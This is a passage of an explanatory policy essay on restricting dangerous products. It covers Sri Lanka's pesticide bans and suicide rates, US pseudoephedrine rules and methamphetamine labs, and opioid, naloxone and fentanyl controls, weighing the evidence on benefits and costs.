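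A ban on a less toxic pesticide can therefore have a negative targetedness ratio, because it takes a useful product from farmers and increases harm if they switch to a deadlier one. Regulators have to know how dangerous the likely replacement is before they withdraw a product, and monitor the effects afterwards.

### Could something else explain the fall?

Better hospital care could also explain the fall in deaths, because Sri Lanka opened more emergency departments during these years, trained more doctors in toxicology and made antidotes easier to obtain. Buckley, Fahim and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Case fatality of agricultural pesticides after self-poisoning in Sri Lanka*, using data on 34,902 patients at nine hospitals. The share of patients who died fell from 10.5 per cent in 2002–2006 to 3.7 per cent in 2013–2019. If treatment had been the main cause, the death rate should have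 fallen about as steeply among patients who took products that were never banned, but it fell only modestly. Buckley and colleagues attribute most of the overall decline to the bans.

A more serious problem for the long-run claim is that suicide began to decline among young people well before the last Class I products were banned in 1995. Knipe and colleagues (2014) found that the decline began in the early 1980s among 17- to 25-year-olds and in the late 1980s among 26- to 35-year-olds. They suggest that shops and households may have become more careful with pesticides after the 1980 Act, and that many young women had moved abroad or to cities for work. Both explanations are plausible but unproven. Among men over 55, however, the rate kept rising until the mid-1990s and then fell quickly. So the bans probably account for much of the decline after 1995, but they cannot explain why it began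 earlier among the young.

Social change fits the timing less well. Unemployment fell steadily, with no sudden drop when the bans took effect, and alcohol consumption rose. Farmers' total pesticide use partly recovered after a low in 2012, while pesticide suicides kept falling. The end of the civil war in 2009 is harder to rule out because it came during the 2008–2011 phase-out, but it could not have caused the decline that began in 1995. The strongest evidence against all these explanations is that pesticide suicides fell below the trend while suicides by other methods rose above it. Peace, jobs or better mental health should have reduced suicides by other methods too.

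The Sri Lankan bans have no comparison group because they applied to the whole country at once. The research community is also small. Dawson and colleagues supplied evidence for the 2008 decision, and several of them later helped to evaluate it. Results from other countries are therefore valuable.

### Bans and licences in other countries

*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on pesticides, gases and medicines. Of the 23 studies on pesticides, which covered 15 countries, 19 reported a fall in pesticide suicides.

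Lim and colleagues could calculate a rate ratio for seven of the restrictions. This is the suicide rate about five years after the restriction divided by the rate in the year before it, so a ratio of 0.5 means that the rate halved.

| Place | Restriction | Pesticide suicides | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Licence | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| Germany | Withdrawal | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Sri Lanka (2008–2011) | Ban | 0.46 | 0.98 |
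| South Korea | Ban | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Inner Mongolia, China | Ban | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| Bangladesh | Ban | 0.69 | Not available |
| Crete, Greece | Withdrawal | 0.86 | 1.01 |

The result for Crete is too uncertain to show a rise or a fall. All the ratios compare before and after without adjusting for existing trends. This makes a large difference for Sri Lanka, where suicide by other methods appears flat at 0.98 but was 23 per cent above the trend in Knipe and colleagues' evaluation.

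Lim and colleagues also tested for substitution across 29 restrictions on all kinds of poison. If everyone had switched methods, each fall of one death per 100,000 from the restricted poison would have been matched by a rise of one from other methods, a slope of −1. They found a slope of −0.06 (confidence interval −0.25 to 0.14). This is good evidence against complete substitution, but it does not rule out partial substitution in a particular country, because suicide by other methods varied widely for unrelated reasons. In eight of the countries that made household gas less toxic, for instance, other suicides later rose by 25 to 66 per cent. Lim and colleagues attribute such rises to historical trends, but their data are not enough to establish whether this is correct.

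In their review, bans were followed by a fall in suicides more often than occupational licences, which let only certain workers buy a product. Britain introduced a licence for one weedkiller in 1972, and suicides involving it rose from between 5 and 10 in 1971 to 30 in 1977. Ireland did the same in 1975, and suicides rose from 7 in 1974 to 13 in 1976. But Finland's 1960 licence was followed by the largest proportional fall in the table. Three licences are too few to show that licensing fails in general, especially as the death counts for two of them were very small.

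Licensing buyers would have suited Sri Lanka poorly because the households at risk included those of farmers who would have qualified for a licence. The country does license sellers. According to *Vendor-based restrictions on pesticide sales to prevent pesticide self-poisoning*, a pilot study, shopkeepers must attend a day's training and pass an exam, but the course does not cover how to recognise a customer at risk. Weerasinghe and colleagues report that devices for safer household storage did not reduce pesticide self-poisoning in a randomised trial.

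### What the bans cost farmers

Some agronomists and the pesticide industry had warned that bans would reduce harvests or raise prices. Manuweera and colleagues checked this for the 1995 and 1998 bans. They compared Sri Lanka's yields of cereals, pulses and root crops with those of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh from 1980 to 2005, and examined rice and 13 vegetable crops within the country. Yields varied from year to year but did not drop after either ban. The cost of growing rice rose about 2.5-fold between 1990 and 2003, in line with the currency's fall, and did not jump when the bans began.

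Two of the pesticides withdrawn in 1995 had made up 60 to 75 per cent of Sri Lanka's imports of organophosphates, a major group of insecticides. Farmers coped because the agriculture ministry had ensured there was an affordable alternative for each crop and pest. Rice yields also depend mostly on water, soil nutrients and the variety planted, and labour and fuel made up over three-quarters of the cost of growing rice.

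A small loss, or a large one for a few growers, might not show up in national averages. Manuweera worked in the pesticide registrar's office, so he had a stake in the answer, and the comparison ended before the 2008–2011 bans. The main evidence on the effect of those bans is that average rice yields kept rising. Further bans may be more expensive. One of the two insecticides that now cause many of the deaths is the only product officially recommended against one pest of cucumbers and gourds, so Weerasinghe and colleagues want researchers to find a substitute before the government withdraws the insecticide.

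In 2021 Sri Lanka abruptly halted imports of synthetic fertiliser and pesticides to make farming organic. Rice harvests fell sharply, and the government abandoned most of the policy within the year. The earlier bans had removed a few pesticides, usually over several years, and left farmers with others that did the same job. The 2021 ban removed those alternatives too, along with fertiliser, which affects yields much more than pesticides do. The lost harvests are therefore weak evidence against withdrawing a few very toxic pesticides when farmers have alternatives.

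## Prescriptions for cold medicine used to make methamphetamine

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant in many cold and allergy medicines. Millions of Americans bought it for a blocked nose, and a few bought it to make methamphetamine, an addictive stimulant. Unlike the pesticides that Sri Lanka banned, it had no equally good over-the-counter substitute. American governments kept it on sale but restricted access in stages, first regulating wholesale suppliers and eventually, in two states, requiring a prescription.

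Methamphetamine harms the people who take it, wherever it comes from. Making it also causes fires, burns and toxic waste that harm people near the laboratory, which is often somebody's home. Restricting the ingredient can reduce the harm from laboratories without reducing the harm from taking the drug.

### Closing two suppliers in 1995

A 1988 US law regulated bulk powder of pseudoephedrine and its close relative ephedrine, but not finished medicines. Methamphetamine producers switched to these, and laws passed in 1993, 1996 and 2000 each covered some of what the earlier ones had left out. In May 1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) used its new powers to shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the ingredients for the country's illegal methamphetamine.

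Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled afterwards and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines dropped by 50 per cent, admissions for treatment by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months.

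According to The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, the study compared California data from before and after the closures. Such a large and sudden change is hard to attribute to anything other than the closures. The speed of the recovery is a less certain guide to how long the effects of such controls last, because other things in the drug market were changing too.

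The 1995 action was well targeted because it burdened distributors instead of patients. It worked because so few companies supplied the ingredient. In a passage Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*, Dobkin and Nicosia concluded that the success might be difficult to repeat for drugs with less centralised sources.

Some evidence suggests that controls on bulk chemicals can have longer-lasting effects. *Reduced US Cocaine, Methamphetamine Use Linked to Commercial Chemical Controls* (R&D World, 2016), a University of Arizona press release, reports that the numbers of cocaine and methamphetamine users fell substantially and had stayed lower for about eight years. The falls coincided with limits on two commercial chemicals, but an association in national figures is weaker evidence than the abrupt break in 1995.

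### Behind the counter

In 2004 police across the United States reported 24,155 methamphetamine laboratory incidents, which include dumpsites and finds of chemicals or equipment as well as working laboratories. *Drug Control* (2013), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the response. Oklahoma began to restrict shop sales of the cold medicine in 2004, and more than 30 other states had followed by November 2005. The federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which took effect in stages during 2006, applied similar rules nationwide. Shops had to keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check each buyer's identity and log the sale. Buyers were limited to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month.

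Methamphetamine laboratory incidents fell to 6,951 in 2007, then more than doubled to 15,314 in 2010. Officials blamed a new small-scale production method and groups of buyers who each stayed within the purchase limit. By the end of 2012, 19 states had electronic systems that blocked sales above the limit, but GAO found that these had not reduced incidents. Some police officers thought that blocking sales made investigations harder, because they could have used a log of excessive purchases to identify suspects.

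The national decline had started before most of the rules, so the raw counts overstate what the rules achieved. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) compared the change in each state after its law with the change over the same months in states without one, allowing for each state's existing trend. They could do this because 35 states introduced their laws at different times between 2004 and 2006. The laws reduced the number of laboratories police discovered by 36 per cent, from an average of 14 a month in each state to about nine. If the sales logs also made laboratories easier to find, the true reduction in laboratories was larger.

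The effect on small and medium laboratories was clear, but the 22 per cent fall among the largest could have been due to chance. Dobkin and colleagues estimate that total production capacity within a state fell by about 26 per cent.

They found no matching fall in drug use. The share of workplace drug tests that were positive did not change, and the confidence interval excludes a change of more than about a tenth. Tests of hospital patients were less precise but also showed no significant effect. Across states, both measures closely tracked survey estimates of methamphetamine use. The drug's price stayed near $49 a gram, its purity if anything rose slightly, and arrests for selling or possessing drugs of this type did not change.

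### Why the drug stayed available

The simplest explanation is that most American users did not depend on American laboratories. Dobkin and colleagues cite a DEA estimate that all but the largest domestic laboratories together supplied only 35 per cent of the methamphetamine consumed in 2004. If the rules cut that supply by 26 per cent, the country's total supply fell by about 9 per cent, before any increase in imports.

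A loss of 9 per cent might not show up in drug tests. The tests detect whether someone has taken methamphetamine in the past few days, but provide little information about how much. The study therefore rules out a large fall in the number of users but not a small fall in the amount they took. The steady price is better evidence that other suppliers made up the loss, since a lasting shortage should have raised it.

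Production in Mexico grew at about the time the state laws took effect. Between 2004 and 2006, seizures at the south-western border rose by 19 per cent, and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35 per cent. By one estimate, large laboratories, mostly in Mexico, supplied 65 per cent of the American market just before the laws and 80 per cent afterwards.

Mexico restricted imports of pseudoephedrine and ephedrine in 2008 and 2009. Some production then returned to small American laboratories, while large Mexican producers turned to other ingredients, which American pharmacy rules could not restrict. By 2021, producers used the cold medicine less because alternatives had become cheaper and easier to obtain, according to Our Tupelo, a Mississippi news site.

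### Oregon, Mississippi and their neighbours

Oregon passed a law in 2005 requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine, and it took effect in July 2006. Mississippi followed in July 2010. Meth lab incidents in Oregon fell from 632 in 2004 to 232 in 2005 and 11 in 2011, according to Safety News Alert's *Would prescription-only pseudoephedrine cut down on meth use?*, which takes its counts from GAO. In Mississippi, they fell from 960 in 2009 to 321 in 2011.

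| State | Prescription rule | Period | Change in laboratory incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | From July 2006 | 2005–2011 | −95% |
| Washington | None | 2005–2011 | −94% |
| California | None | 2005–2011 | −76% |
| Mississippi | From July 2010 | 2009–2011 | −67% |
| Louisiana | None | 2009–2011 | −57% |
| Arkansas | Only for buyers without accepted identification, from 2011 | 2009–2011 | −54% |

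Nearly two-thirds of Oregon's decline after 2004 came before the prescription rule, and Washington had almost as large a decline without one. The figures for 2011 are also too low in many states, because DEA money for cleaning up laboratories ran out for much of that year and police had less reason to report what they found.

GAO nevertheless found that the rule reduced the rate of incidents by more than 90 per cent, using a statistical model that compared Oregon with other states and adjusted for population, policing, drug arrests and distance from Mexico. A second method also showed a reduction but could not establish its size. Cunningham and colleagues, and separately Stomberg and Sharma, had found no such effect in 2012. GAO attributes the disagreement to different models and to records that officials added later.

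Carnevale Associates' *Pseudoephedrine Prescription Laws in Oregon and Mississippi* (2015), a review funded by a federal grant, goes to the other extreme and calls the link between the laws and the decline "spurious". It cites similar falls in neighbouring states and plentiful imports from Mexico, but includes no statistical tests. The rule most likely removed some of the few laboratories Oregon still had in 2006. Even a 90 per cent reduction from that level is small compared with the earlier decline.

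Purchases in neighbouring states also weakened the rule. Between October 2011 and August 2012, people with Oregon identification bought pseudoephedrine in nearby states more than 30,000 times, and people with Mississippi identification did so more than 172,000 times over a somewhat longer period. Many of these buyers probably wanted it for colds. But Oregon police traced the medicine in some of the remaining laboratory cases, and it had come from another state each time. Arkansas and Alabama later restricted sales to out-of-state customers.

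### Which harms fell

Fewer laboratories meant less harm to the people around them. GAO reports that laboratories across the country affected more than 21,000 children between 2002 and 2011. Tennessee took 1,625 children from homes with laboratories into foster care in five years, at a cost of $70.1 million. Oregon officials, by contrast, said they had not removed a child from a home with an active laboratory since 2007. Mississippi recorded 81 per cent fewer children in danger from drugs in the first year of its prescription rule.

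Clean-up costs in Oregon had already fallen from $980,000 in 2002 to $580,000 in 2005, before the prescription rule, and were down to $43,000 in 2011. Fires and explosions are harder to count, because patients tend to hide how they got their burns. The burns are also expensive to treat. One hospital spent more than $2 million on each of two patients.

Harm from using the drug did not fall in the same way. In Oregon, methamphetamine-related deaths rose after 2007 and peaked in 2014, when Carnevale Associates found that the drug had overtaken heroin as the state's leading cause of drug deaths. Nationally, *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder* reports that use declined for a few years after the retail rules, but the share of people who had taken methamphetamine in the past year then rose by 195 per cent between 2010 and 2018. Overdose deaths involving methamphetamine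 and similar stimulants rose nearly five-fold between 2012 and 2018, according to *Development and evaluation of a social marketing campaign to address methamphetamine use*.

Some of the later deaths reflect the spread of fentanyl, a very potent opioid. Friedman and Shover found in a 2023 paper, quoted in Drug War Facts' *Methamphetamine and Amphetamine-Type Stimulants*, that by 2021 stimulants were the most common other drugs involved in fentanyl deaths in every state. The rise in deaths shows that any effect the medicine rules had on the drug's supply did not last, but it does not show that the rules made things worse.

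Methamphetamine has also remained highly pure despite the controls. American sentencing rules punish dealers far more severely when the drug is at least 80 per cent pure, which makes sense only if purity distinguishes major dealers from minor ones. In testimony to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025), the drug-policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins argued that the conditions for basing sentences on purity no longer hold in the American market.

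### What patients lost

Mississippi's sales figures are the best indication of the burden. Excluding over-the-counter sales at Walmart, pharmacies in the state sold or dispensed about 749,000 packs of pseudoephedrine products in 2009 and 191,000 in 2011, a fall of 74 per cent. Some of the 558,000 packs no longer sold would have gone to illegal producers, and some customers bought theirs in another state. The other customers went without or used something else.

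The main alternative on open shelves was phenylephrine, but its sales fell by 4 per cent over the same period. In 2007 advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged it effective at the approved dose. In 2023 another panel concluded that it does not work as a decongestant when taken by mouth, and in 2024 the FDA proposed removing it from oral cold medicines. Patients who switched to it therefore probably lost more relief than GAO could have known in 2013.

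Many doctors agreed to prescribe by telephone, so patients did not always need a visit. Medical associations in both states reported little extra work, and pharmacy boards received few complaints. But nobody had surveyed patients since the rules began, and those without insurance or a regular doctor probably paid the most.

GAO declined to estimate the total burden. A rough estimate is $6.2 million a year, which assumes that each of the 170,000 additional prescriptions cost a patient $20 in fees and time, and that half of the missing packs would have gone to patients who did without and lost $10 of benefit each. An industry-funded study reported by Pink Sheet, a trade publication, estimated that a similar law in Oklahoma would cost $59 million a year. At the same cost per resident, the total for Mississippi would be about $47 million.

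Whether the rule was worth $6.2 million depends on how many laboratories it prevented. If it caused the whole fall of 639 incidents, the burden was about $9,700 per incident prevented. If incidents would have fallen as much as they did in Louisiana or Arkansas without the rule, it prevented only about 100, at $62,000 each. Clean-up cost Mississippi little more than $1,000 an incident in 2010. Foster care in Tennessee cost about $43,000 a child, but nationally police reported only one affected child for every seven incidents. At $9,700 the rule could plausibly pass the misuse-use test, especially since the clean-up and foster care figures leave out lasting harm to children. At $62,000 it would pass only if serious burns were common, and at the industry's figure it would almost certainly fail.

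### Repeal

Both states repealed their rules by large majorities in 2021. Mississippi's Senate voted 42 to 4 and its House 117 to 3, and the governor approved the bill on 17 March (LegiScan, *MS SB2119*, 2021). Oregon's House voted 54 to 4 in April, and its Senate 27 to 2 in June. Since 1 January 2022, pharmacists in both states have been able to sell the medicine without a prescription to adults who show identification, after checking an electronic log. Oregon's limits are 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month, and Mississippi's monthly limit is 7.2 grams, according to the trade association for makers of non-prescription medicines (CHPA, 2021).

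The Consumer Healthcare Products Association had long opposed prescription rules, and its members pay for the electronic log that most states use. But Bill Post, who sponsored the Oregon bill to end the prescription requirement, said the old law had been effective. "It worked," he said in Hermiston Herald's *Bill erasing requirement for pseudoephedrine prescription passes House* (2021). "Meth labs went way down to almost nothing." According to KOIN, he argued that people with colds should not need to see a doctor for a common medicine when no other state required a prescription. By then, meth production had moved to Mexico.

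A low number of laboratories could mean that a prescription rule is still working or that it is no longer needed. To help tell which, Oregon could have compared itself with Washington, which had a larger population and no such rule but recorded only 33 incidents in 2011. That comparison would have supported repealing the rule, or at least suspending it as a trial, long before 2021.

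## Opioids: restricting the drugs and easing access to the remedies

Opioids relieve pain, but they are addictive, and an overdose can stop a person breathing. They include prescription medicines such as oxycodone, the illegal drug heroin, and fentanyl, which hospitals use in tiny amounts and traffickers sell on the street. *The Fentanyl Crisis* (Felbab-Brown, 2025) divides the American epidemic into four phases: an oversupply of prescription opioids in the 1990s, a rise in heroin in the 2000s, a surge in fentanyl after 2012, and most recently fentanyl mixed with all kinds of other drugs.

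American governments made prescription opioids harder to obtain and two remedies easier to obtain: naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, and buprenorphine, which treats addiction. Restricting opioids was riskier than restricting cold medicine because some patients had severe pain and no good alternative, and people who were already dependent had a strong reason to find another supply.

### The new OxyContin tablet

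Overdose deaths from prescription painkillers nearly quadrupled between 1999 and 2010. In August 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a slow-release oxycodone tablet that many people misused, replaced it with a version that was harder to tamper with. The change looked unusually well targeted, because it made misuse harder while patients who took the tablet as directed got the same medicine as before.

The new tablet replaced the old one nationwide at once, so there was no unaffected state to compare against. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been beforehand. If the change pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states with the most misuse, and they did. In an earlier version, they reported that the difference appeared immediately after the reformulation,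 and that they had less evidence of a fall in opioid deaths overall. They concluded that the heroin epidemic of those years was largely due to the new tablet.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. Heroin deaths rose faster in places where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. They estimate that for each painkiller death the reformulated tablet prevented, there was one additional heroin death.

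Heroin was already becoming more available, so it might have spread in the same states without the new tablet. But a gradual expansion would not explain why the trend turned within a month of the tablet's arrival. The evidence is stronger for the timing of the switch than for how much of the later heroin epidemic it caused, because dealers who found new customers in 2010 had their own reasons to keep expanding.

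If the estimate of one-for-one replacement is right, the share of harm removed was zero, so the targetedness ratio was also zero, however little the change burdened patients. Sri Lanka's bans worked because most of the pesticides left on sale were less deadly than the banned ones. American opioid users, by contrast, moved from a tablet of known strength to a powder whose strength varied from one purchase to the next.

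Defenders could plausibly argue that tamper-resistant tablets help later, because fewer people start misusing them. But overdose deaths kept rising through the following decade, so any such benefit was too small to stop the increase. Evans and colleagues noted in a brief on their study that five states had nevertheless required insurers to cover tamper-resistant opioids, and 15 more were considering similar laws.

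### Databases, dose limits and patients in pain

State prescription databases resemble the electronic log for cold medicine. Pharmacies report each opioid they dispense, and a doctor can look up whether a patient already has a supply from someone else. Few doctors used the early databases, so from about 2012 states began to make the check compulsory. The economists Thomas Buchmueller and Colleen Carey (2018) found that compulsory checks reduced signs of misuse in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans, such as patients collecting prescriptions from many doctors. Databases that doctors were free to ignore had no measurable effect. Laws that required a check in most circumstances had a larger effect than laws that required one only when a doctor was suspicious.

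Reducing suspicious prescriptions does not necessarily reduce deaths. A database check can cut off a supply without treating the addiction, and Bokyung Kim (2021) estimated that compulsory checks raised heroin deaths. Studies have found different effects on total overdose deaths. The effect of the laws is hard to isolate because fentanyl was spreading at different speeds in different states while they were being introduced.

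Dose limits also harmed some patients who were already taking high doses. In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to avoid raising a patient's daily dose to the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine or more without careful justification. The advice was voluntary, but insurers, pharmacies and some states treated the figure as a ceiling. Some doctors cut the doses of patients who had been above it for years, or stopped prescribing opioids to them. In 2019 the Food and Drug Administration warned that sudden withdrawal of the drugs had led to uncontrolled pain, severe distress and suicide.

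Alicia Agnoli and colleagues (2021) measured the risk in the records of 113,618 patients on stable, fairly high doses. After a dose reduction, patients had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal crises per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 in periods without a reduction. Mental health crises such as suicide attempts were more than twice as frequent. Doctors may have cut doses most often for patients they already worried about, so the reductions may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the results cast doubt on the assumption that a lower dose is always safer for someone who has depended on the drug for years. When CDC revised its advice in 2022, it stopped recommending the 90-milligram threshold and warned against abrupt cuts.

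These patients are easy to miscount when comparing misuse with legitimate use. A person whose doctor stops an effective painkiller loses a legitimate benefit. If he then buys from a dealer and overdoses, he is counted as a case of misuse, and the harm looks like a reason for tighter control. Pharmacies dispensed about 81 opioid prescriptions per 100 Americans in 2012 and 43 in 2020, while yearly opioid deaths roughly tripled. Fentanyl caused most of that rise, and many of its victims had never been pain patients, but the figures show that the number of prescriptions was by then a poor measure of total harm.

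### Does naloxone make people less careful?

Naloxone makes an opioid overdose less likely to kill, so people might respond to easier access to it by using more opioids.

Before naloxone was sold over the counter, states passed laws that let pharmacists supply it without an individual prescription or protected people from lawsuits for giving it. In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), the economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee used differences in when states passed these laws to estimate their effects. They estimated that the laws increased opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, and they found no fall in deaths nationwide. In the Midwest, they estimated that opioid deaths rose by 14 per cent.

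Other economists used the same kind of comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. Daniel Rees and colleagues (2017) estimated that the laws reduced opioid deaths by 9 to 11 per cent. Rahi Abouk, Rosalie Pacula and David Powell (2019) found that the effect depended on what the laws allowed. Where pharmacists could supply naloxone on their own authority, fatal overdoses were about a quarter lower in the second year and a third lower after that, but weaker laws had no clear effect.

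The disagreement depends largely on fentanyl, which reached the Midwest in quantity at about the time many states there changed their naloxone laws. A rise in deaths could therefore be due to fentanyl rather than naloxone. The laws are also a poor measure of how much naloxone people had, which is why the distinction made by Abouk and colleagues matters. Emergency visits could rise without anyone taking more risks, because a person who survives one overdose can have another, and a bystander who gives naloxone may then call an ambulance. Doleac and Mukherjee's mechanism is possible, but their results do not establish that the harm from it outweighs the lives saved.

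### Fewer rules, little change in use

The Food and Drug Administration approved a naloxone spray for sale without a prescription in March 2023, and it reached shops that September. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, cite an early study in which only about 9 per cent of pharmacies chose to stock it. Many people get naloxone free from community groups, so the pharmacy figure does not measure the total supply.

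Ambulance records give a better idea of how often bystanders use naloxone. The share of naloxone-related calls in which someone had given the drug before the crew arrived rose from about 16 per cent in early 2022 to 20 per cent in early 2025. Midgette and Reuter think better record-keeping explains much of the increase, because the share of cases in which nobody had given it stayed flat. The records omit overdoses that a friend reversed without calling an ambulance, so they could miss some of naloxone's benefit.

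Buprenorphine is an opioid too, but it is less likely than methadone, the older treatment, to cause an overdose. Doctors used to need a special registration, the X-waiver, to prescribe it for addiction, and the waiver capped how many patients they could treat. In 2021 the government removed an eight-hour training requirement for doctors treating up to 30 patients. In January 2023 Congress abolished the waiver, so any clinician authorised to prescribe drugs in buprenorphine's legal category could prescribe it for addiction to any number of patients.

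In the first year after the waiver was abolished, the number of clinicians prescribing buprenorphine rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000 a month, but the number of patients hardly changed. The national dispensing rate also stayed roughly level from 2019 to 2024. Removing an access control increases use only if the control was what held use down, and the waiver was evidently not the main obstacle. Half the doctors who held one had not been using it, and patients still faced charges, stigma and the loss of public insurance that many had gained during the pandemic.

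### Why bans favour strong drugs

A smuggler pays for transport and risks prison for each package, whatever it contains, so smuggling favours more potent drugs. Suppose moving a kilogram across a border costs $10,000 in transport, bribes and risk. If the kilogram holds 10,000 doses, smuggling adds $1 to each dose. If it holds a drug 25 times as potent, smuggling adds 4 cents. Stricter enforcement increases the advantage of potent drugs by raising the cost per package. Richard Cowan, a campaigner for legal cannabis, called this pattern the "iron law of prohibition" in 1986. American drinkers similarly shifted from beer towards spirits when alcohol was illegal in the 1920s, and back again after it became legal.

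The argument explains why traffickers gain from a compact drug, but it does not predict when one will take over. Heroin was illegal in the United States for decades before fentanyl became common. Most of Europe also bans heroin, but fentanyl has not replaced it there. In *The Future of Fentanyl and Other Synthetic Opioids* (2019), Bryce Pardo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, attributed fentanyl's spread more to suppliers' decisions than to demand from users, many of whom did not want it. Enforcement may have made the switch profitable, but suppliers also needed cheap chemicals and the knowledge to make fentanyl from them.

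Fentanyl is about 100 times as potent as morphine and 50 times as potent as heroin, so a very small quantity supplies the whole United States. In 2022 a federal commission on synthetic opioid trafficking estimated that Americans consumed 3 to 5 tonnes of pure fentanyl a year, whereas RAND researchers had estimated heroin consumption in 2016 at 47 tonnes. Even 5 tonnes a year is only about 14 kilograms a day, and roughly 20,000 lorries and 200,000 cars enter from Mexico daily. Inspectors cannot search most of these vehicles without stopping trade.

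In the 2023 fiscal year, border officers seized about 12 tonnes of fentanyl powder and pills, which are mostly filler. Estimated yearly consumption is less than half that weight, but it counts only the pure drug, so comparing the two figures is misleading. Sellers can also replace a lost shipment cheaply when its contents cost little to produce.

Fentanyl's potency helps smugglers but makes dosing more dangerous for users, because a small mixing error can make an ordinary dose fatal. Researchers at the University of North Carolina, who have analysed more than 23,000 drug samples from 42 states, think variation in fentanyl content contributes more to overdoses than average strength does. People used to a weak supply are in most danger when a strong batch arrives.

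### China's controls and the move to ingredients

Chinese companies supplied much of the fentanyl that first reached American users, often by post. China had banned particular versions of the drug, but sellers could offer a slightly different one that the law did not name. In May 2019 China began controlling all fentanyl-related substances as a class, so the law covered those altered versions too.

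Mexican criminal groups then took over production, using ingredients from Chinese companies, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026) describes. Like the American rules on cold medicine, the control displaced production. It also changed what governments had to watch, from a finished drug with few lawful buyers to industrial chemicals, some of which have many lawful buyers.

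In November 2023 President Biden and President Xi agreed on action against suppliers of these chemicals. Chinese authorities later arrested about 300 people and moved to restrict roughly 55 more substances. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that China had closed 286 companies and removed about 160,000 advertisements between October 2023 and August 2025. These counts measure enforcement effort, and other companies may have taken over the trade. An employee of one Chinese manufacturer told the newspaper that some firms had left the business but that sales of controlled chemicals abroad continued. Enforcement varied widely by locality.

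### The dispute over falling deaths

American overdose deaths began to fall sharply in 2023. The figures below are estimates from death certificates for overlapping 12-month periods. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) gives the peak and the April 2026 figure. The calendar-year figures are from *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (CDC, 2026). The CDC published the March 2026 figure when it launched a new data service (CDC, 2026).

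| 12 months ending | Estimated overdose deaths, all drugs |
|---|---|
| August 2023 (peak) | 112,418 |
| December 2024 | 81,313 |
| December 2025 | 69,973 |
| March 2026 | 67,798 |
| April 2026 | 66,937 |

US overdose deaths in the year to April 2026 were 40 per cent below the peak, though the fall has slowed. CDC adjusts the recent totals for late reports and revises them as investigations finish. Deaths fell in 842 counties in the year to March 2026 but rose in 430 (Jennings 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*). CDC withholds the counts for nearly half of all counties because they are so small.

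Nearly all of the decline involved fentanyl. Liu (2026) told Congress that deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, fell from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024. Midgette and Reuter find that deaths without fentanyl have stayed at 21,000 to 22,000 a year since 2018. Deaths involving cocaine and methamphetamine fell too, but many of those people had also taken fentanyl. A general decline in drug use would probably have reduced deaths without fentanyl as well, so the explanation must be specific to fentanyl or to how people use it.

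A study in *Science* in January 2026, by Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and colleagues, argued that the supply of fentanyl had suffered a shock. Reuter, who helped MacCoun develop the formula for total harm, is also an author of the Brookings essay with Midgette, so the essay is not an independent check on the study. The main evidence is that several indicators moved together:

- Posts about fentanyl shortages on the discussion site Reddit rose in July 2023, spiked later that year and stayed high in 2024, according to the Inter-American Dialogue (2026), a think tank.
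- The Drug Enforcement Administration found that fentanyl's purity fell throughout 2024, and reported that many producers in Mexico were having difficulty obtaining ingredients.
- Seizures of fentanyl also fell.
- Deaths fell at about the same time in Canada, which has different drug policies but whose traffickers also buy ingredients from China.

None of this evidence is conclusive alone. Seizures can fall because smugglers send less or because officers find less, and the drop in purity was documented mainly after deaths had started to decline. The Canadian comparison is the most useful because it casts doubt on any explanation that depends on an American law. But both countries also went through the pandemic, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of fentanyl supply.

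Nabarun Dasgupta, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, objects that the decline began at different times in different states, which the national total does not show. Death rates peaked in eight states in 2020, in 17 more in 2021, and in another 20 before mid-2023. A shock in the summer of 2023 cannot have caused declines that had already begun. He links the earlier surge to successive waves of Covid, and cites an estimate that the pandemic and its restrictions could account for up to 49 per cent of the rise in deaths in 2020. Supporters of the supply account can reply that every region had its steepest decline in 2024. A shock could have accelerated the decline in some states and started it in others.

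China's role in any shock is much less certain than the shock itself. Deaths began to fall months before the November 2023 summit. Keith Humphreys, a co-author of the *Science* study, suggests that China may have begun its crackdown before announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution doubts this, because relations with Washington were tense at the time and Beijing would have wanted to publicise its enforcement. An American official who took part in the diplomacy, writing for Carnegie India (2026), sees a "remarkable convergence" between the decline and the evidence of a shock, but he has an interest in the policy's success. The Cato Institute, a think tank critical of drug prohibition, published a reply accepting that there may have been a shock but arguing that the study underestimates how well illegal markets adapt.

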